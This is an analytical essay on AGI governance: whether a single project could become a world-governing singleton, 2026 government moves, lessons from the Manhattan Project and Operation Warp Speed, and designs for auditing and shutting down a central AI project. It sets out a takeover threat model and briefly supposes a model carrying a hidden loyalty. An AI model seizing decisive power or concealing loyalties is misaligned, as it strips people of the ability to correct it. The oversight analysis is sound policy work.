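If AI starts to improve itself very quickly, the choice between one project and several may not last. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out how the first project to build a general AI system could end up governing the world without planning to:

1. The project learns how to make its AI follow instructions, and has to decide whose. The obvious answer is its own board.
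2. The AI helps to build better AI, and within a short time the project has systems far beyond human ability, while everyone else is still behind.
3. Those systems give the project the means to take control. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed or stop them from building similar AI.
4. The board then decides what happens next. It may hand power back, but that is its own choice.

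Such a project would be what Bostrom calls a singleton. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule this out. Whether it happens depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders, such as chip makers. It also depends on whether the leader's advantage compounds, and the evidence on that is mixed so far.

The chance of reaching this position also depends on what kind of organisation runs the project. A private company is the least likely to reach it, because its government has police and soldiers and could seize the company first. Other countries could restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, but they would find it harder to restrain an alliance that included the whole supply chain. Forethought nevertheless thinks that the prospect of a world government makes an alliance of democracies more desirable,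 even though it would be harder to restrain, because its members could stop one another from turning it into a dictatorship.

Mistakes made by a world government of this kind would also be unusually hard to correct. Ordinary governments lose power when voters reject them, rivals defeat them or their leaders die. A project whose AI gave it a decisive advantage might face no rivals, and AI systems do not age, nor do their values change between generations unless somebody retrains them. If the board wrote a mistaken idea of the good life into the systems' instructions, the systems could keep applying it for centuries.

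Soviet biology shows how outsiders can help correct an error. In 1948 the Soviet government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and for years Soviet biologists could not openly teach it. Meanwhile, scientists in other countries discovered the structure of DNA. When Lysenko lost his influence in the 1960s, Soviet biologists could learn from foreign work what they had missed. Under a world government there would be no foreign work to learn from. The same project would also control the AI systems that people might otherwise use to discover the error.

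Small differences in the chance of correction add up over time. A bad policy with a 5% chance of reversal each year has only an 8% chance of lasting fifty years, but at 0.1% a year, that chance rises to 95%. Several projects can also lock in bad outcomes if leaving a dangerous race is too risky for any of them, but a race at least leaves somebody with the power to try something else.

For this reason, Forethought recommends that any founding agreement be temporary, with a fixed date for renegotiation, as the satellite organisation Intelsat had. People could then make the permanent decisions with more experience and help from AI. This is sensible but does not fully solve the problem. Intelsat's members could insist on renegotiating because Intelsat had no army, whereas a project that could disarm every country would have to be willing to give up its power when the date arrived.

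### What governments did in 2026

No government had merged its leading AI developers by early December 2026, although several governments had moved closer to their developers. In the United States, the federal government began taking part in decisions about individual models. In May, Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model, and that intelligence and security officials wanted to be in charge instead.

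On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration also announced an accord with AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance said it preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

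These steps leave the companies separate, but they matter to the argument about power because they create some of the ties to government that Hadshar and Davidson expected from a merger. Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026) treats the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, as a mobilisation of the whole country. The mission aims to build a single national AI platform for science from federal agencies' data. It centralises data and tools but not the companies that train the leading models. If Beijing nevertheless sees it as a national project, China could speed up its own AI development, as it might after a merger, even though the American companies remain separate.

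Other American proposals concern ownership. In June Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies as a one-time tax and put it in a public fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). Somin objected in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the plan would violate the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation and give the government dangerous control over a vital industry. In October Ackerman called for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), because he did not want a few very rich men to control such a dangerous technology.

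Both sides worry about concentrated power, but they disagree about whether companies or the state would abuse it more. Public ownership would not by itself reduce the number of projects. A public fund could own half of each of five companies and let them keep competing, although a single large shareholder in all five would have less reason to want competition.

In December seven European countries launched another project, a non-profit laboratory in Paris called EFAI, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in initial funding, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. EFAI is meant to reduce Europe's dependence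 on American and Chinese companies. Its budget is about what AMI Labs raised, and far too small to match the leading developers at training ever larger language models. If EFAI tries anyway, Europe will have one more developer of the same kind of system, probably some way behind. EFAI could add more variety with that money by backing a method that the leading developers have neglected.

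## Central funding with several competing methods

A government can put one authority in charge of a technology and have that authority pay for several ways of building it. The United States did this with the atomic bomb in the 1940s and with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

### The Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split easily and make others split. Uranium-235 will do, but it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and differs from the rest by about 1% in weight. Plutonium, which forms inside nuclear reactors, will also do. In the spring of 1942 American scientists were working on reactors and on three main ways of separating uranium:

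- In gaseous diffusion, pumps push uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster.
- In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more sharply.
- In a centrifuge, a fast-spinning tube throws the heavier molecules outwards.

The committee in charge could not tell which method was ahead, so on 23 May it recommended developing all four as fast as possible, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Breakthroughs* (2014). James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the warning and describes what happened to each method.

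Expert rankings of the methods changed within weeks. In November 1942 a scientific committee ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A review panel then wanted to put gaseous diffusion first and build only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant objected that a diffusion plant would produce nothing until all of it was running, while the electromagnetic method might yield enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. They compromised on a medium-sized electromagnetic plant, and President Roosevelt approved the whole programme on 28 December. Three of the panel's four members came from DuPont, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, and so had a stake in the reactors, which the project's director, General Leslie Groves, had just told the company to build.

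The bomb itself also had competing designs. A "gun" would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, while an "implosion" bomb would use explosives to crush a plutonium core. The laboratory at Los Alamos gave priority to the gun and kept a small group on implosion as a backup. In spring 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so a plutonium gun would have gone off too early and fizzled. This left the project with no working design for its plutonium, and it didn't have enough uranium to rely on the uranium gun. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved most of his staff to implosion within two weeks. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used implosion, and the one dropped on Hiroshima was a uranium gun.

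A method that the project had rejected helped to solve the uranium shortage. Thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes with heat, could enrich uranium only slightly, but Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested feeding its output into the other plants, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's equipment. By April 1945 the uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation in turn. The project could add thermal diffusion so quickly because Abelson had kept developing it outside the project's command. Lenfle concludes that managers can combine competing methods as well as choose between them.

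The centrifuge, by contrast, was abandoned, although many scientists had at first thought it the most promising method. By autumn 1942 the test machine was achieving only 60% of the separation that theory predicted. A plant that had seemed to need 6,000 centrifuges might have needed 25,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, and the machines shook badly at certain speeds. Groves and Conant cut the work back to limited research, and Groves ended it in January 1944. Reed points out in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* that pilot machines were by then performing almost as well as theory allowed.

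Dropping the centrifuge did little harm to the wartime project, which had its bombs by August 1945, but it was a misjudgement of the technology. Centrifuges use far less electricity than gaseous diffusion plants, which newer technology has now replaced worldwide, according to *Uranium Enrichment* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The American authority had backed several methods and still dropped the best one, which the Europeans and Soviets pursued. The United States had once led the field, but it had to rebuild its programme after its spies reported Soviet progress, according to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009).

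### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes an article by the programme's leaders saying that they planned to back two vaccines on each of four technologies. But they announced six vaccines on three technologies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the vaccines' progress.

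| Technology | Companies | Position at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic instructions (mRNA) in a fat droplet | Moderna, Pfizer/BioNTech | Both authorised in December 2020 |
| Harmless virus that carries a gene | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Both in final trials |
| Purified viral protein with a booster ingredient | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Novavax in final trials, Sanofi/GSK not yet |
| Weakened virus that still multiplies | None | No candidate |

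Officials chose vaccines that had good early data, could start final trials between July and November 2020, and could reach 100 million doses by mid-2021. These rules favoured speed but still allowed unproven methods such as mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used before. The two mRNA vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. If officials had backed only the established protein technology, they would have waited much longer, since regulators did not authorise Novavax's protein vaccine until July 2022.

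The six vaccines were less independent than they appear in the table, because all of them trained the immune system to recognise the same "spike" protein. Suppose the spike had an 80% chance of being a good target and that, if it was, each technology had an independent 50% chance of working. Three technologies would then give a 70% chance of at least one working vaccine, and a fourth would raise it to 75%. Adding more technologies could never raise it above 80%, so a funder who wanted a higher chance would have had to back a vaccine with a different target.

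The programme also controlled less than its reputation suggests. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, told BioCentury that Pfizer carried all its own financial risk and made its own technical choices with BioNTech. The government mainly gave Pfizer a financial incentive and helped with supplies and distribution. Officials worked with the other five companies as partners every day. The programme therefore bought one of the two early winners without managing its development. Such a buyer doesn't have to judge methods in advance, but it needs a clear test of what it is buying.

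### What a bomb and a vaccine cannot show about AI

Unlike a bomb or a vaccine, a general AI system could help to choose the next research project. It could read proposals, run experiments and mark the results, and officials might rely on it to decide which of its rivals to fund. If its training gave it a mistaken view of a rival method, that mistake would then affect the budget as well as its answers.

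Success was also easier to recognise. The implosion bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, and vaccinated volunteers caught COVID-19 far less often than the control group. AI has no agreed test of general intelligence, so a central funder could stop too early, with a system that passes its tests but has gaps nobody looked for.

Both programmes are famous because they worked, and both had enormous budgets and an emergency to justify them. Japan's Fifth Generation project was also centrally funded, but it relied mainly on logic programming and ended without commercial success. The two American cases show that a central authority can pursue several methods, but they are poor evidence of how often one would do so.

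### Three arrangements for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would receive cheap access and a share of the equity, while other non-members would lose all trade in AI. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress, and its author has become more hesitant about it since writing it.

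AI development would be less centralised if a single project did the pre-training and private companies adapted and sold its models. The project would do only the post-training it needed for its own research and safety tests, and more than five companies would compete to do the rest. The project could not sell to the public or lobby politicians, so it would have fewer ways to turn its technical lead into money and influence. But it would be allowed to make AI agents for its own research. If AI speeds up AI research, those agents might be its most valuable product, and the competing companies would not necessarily get them.

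A government could reserve public computing for neglected methods without interfering with existing companies. Britain's AI Research Resource, for example, gives researchers access to supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government could reserve a tenth of that machine, about 545 chips, for methods outside the leading approach. AlexNet needed only two graphics cards in 2012, so this could be enough to show that a new method has promise. It would do little, however, for methods that run badly on Nvidia's chips, which may be the ones the market neglects most. To treat those methods fairly, the government would also have to pay for unusual hardware.

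Officials would also need to define the leading approach. If they meant all neural networks, the reserve would exclude LeCun's world models. If they meant only language models, most of the reserved time might go to other neural networks, and researchers in logic might get none.

### When one method is clearly ahead

Economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied parallel research in the 1950s. Lenfle reports that they advised starting several designs while early studies were cheap and shortening the list as estimates improved. They found little benefit in going beyond three or four designs. This is good advice for delivering one product, but a funder who follows it will drop the weaker designs just when pluralists want to keep them.

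Forethought's project could follow this advice and still end up with one method. It may hire several companies, but nothing requires them to use different methods, and today's leading companies would probably all offer language models. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* makes choosing a company a "major decision" that needs two thirds of the votes. A rival would need the same majority to replace a company already chosen.

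Outside the project, members could train models freely up to 10²⁷ calculations. Above that they would need permission, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much AI research by itself. If each chip in the Isambard-AI supercomputer performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the whole machine would take about 15 years to reach the limit. Small rivals could therefore carry on, but any that started to catch up at AI research would have to stop or join the project.

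The pre-training project would preserve competition between sellers but not between methods. Its customers could train the same base model in different ways, which matters more now that post-training contributes so much to a model's abilities, but none of them could test a new design at full scale. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the project to pretrain at least two different designs with separate teams, though the second design would use chips that could otherwise go to the first.

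Of the three, only reserved computing would protect rival methods by rule, and only while they remained small. The Manhattan Project did something similar by keeping a small group at Los Alamos working throughout the war on a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish in time. The United States tested one in 1952.

### Checking the leading system

Operation Warp Speed left the authorisation of its vaccines to the Food and Drug Administration, which relied on trials whose results depended on who fell ill, not on the manufacturer's opinion. A central AI project would need a similar separation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, as well as a team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at every stage of development. This would be better than a review panel drawn mostly from one contractor. But the auditors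 would still work for the project, and they would have no similarly capable system to compare with the project's own.

In Forethought's design, other governments would also have a reason to look for faults, since each would fear domination by the others. They could stop the project if they found a fault, but they could not easily confirm a suspicion about the system's reasoning, because the treaty would prevent them from training a rival system as good at AI research.

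The companies that adapted a shared base model would be better placed to find faults, because they would have skilled engineers, access to the model, and customers to lose if it failed. One of them might discover a hidden loyalty if the model behaved oddly after retraining. But the companies would probably all miss whatever the base model had never learned, and comparing their products would not reveal it.

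Groups using reserved computers could build systems with different weaknesses, but these systems would probably be so much less capable than the one they check that most of their warnings would be false alarms. The groups would do more good by building tools that check particular kinds of answer, as Lean does for proofs, because such a tool does not have to be as capable as the system it checks.

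### Undoing the arrangement

A permanent agreement would have to replace Forethought's temporary treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Until then, the United States would hold 52% of the voting shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including changes to the treaty, would need two thirds, which the other members could not reach without American support.

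The United States could not reach two thirds alone either if every share counted. But the proposal lets companies buy some of the shares as non-voting shares. If companies bought all of the 23% on general sale and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could change the treaty by itself. To prevent this, the proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty includes only the vote-share requirement, so a negotiator from a smaller country should insist on adding the six-founder requirement.

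Forethought adds physical safeguards. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. Members would also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key so that any six founders could rebuild it. If only two founders were needed, the key could be the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each founder would know one other point on the line. Two founders could combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but one couldn't do so alone because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Requiring six founders means using a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine. The protection is weakest when the system is in use, because computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it.

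Intelsat changed because outsiders could compete with it. Its permanent agreements took effect in 1973, but domestic satellites, regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took some of its business, and it became a private company in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The AGI project would ban the most threatening competitors, so its members would have to change it without that pressure.

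A government could end the pre-training monopoly by licensing a second project, and the companies that depended on the first would probably lobby for one. But they would have to relearn large-scale pre-training, which could take years if their specialists had moved to the monopoly. Oppenheimer dealt with a similar problem when he stopped work on the plutonium gun in July 1944. He kept the essential staff and equipment so that the laboratory could resume the work within the next month and lose no more than a month's time. An AI project could similarly keep a cancelled method's code, data and a few experts. This would cost far less than full funding, although the experts might leave if they had no real work to do.

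Reserved computing is the easiest of the three to undo, which is also its main weakness. A minister could give the reserved chips to the leading method in the next budget. A fixed ten-year term would protect the researchers better, but the government would have to keep paying them even if they were achieving nothing.

### Depending on one authority or on investors

The main objection to all three designs is that rival methods inside a central programme survive only while one authority wants them to. Groves ended American centrifuge work with a single decision. In 1986 the government ended it again in favour of separating uranium with lasers, although it had installed more than 1,300 centrifuges at one site and was running another 700 elsewhere, according to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*. An AI authority would be tempted to drop the rivals whenever its favourite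 method improved, and it might also hold the concentrated power that worries Hadshar and Davidson.

Private companies and investors also abandon methods. In 2000 a privatised company ended the laser research and went back to centrifuges, which it considered more practical. AMI Labs and World Labs could lose their investors if language models became good at physical tasks, and no public body is obliged to continue their work.

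If a ministry has an 80% chance each year of continuing to fund an unfashionable method, the chance that it does so for ten years in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Suppose instead that there are five private investors, each with only a 50% chance of funding the method in any year. If they decide independently, there is a 97% chance each year that at least one funds it, and a 73% chance that the method is funded in all ten years. If all five follow the same fashion and make the same choice each year, the ten-year chance falls to 0.1%.

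Investors in AI watch the same benchmarks and often follow one another, so the real figure is probably much closer to the bad case than the example with independent investors suggests. A public reserve would be useful because its officials could choose methods on different grounds. It would lose that advantage if they chose methods by their current scores or asked the leading AI system which ones to fund.
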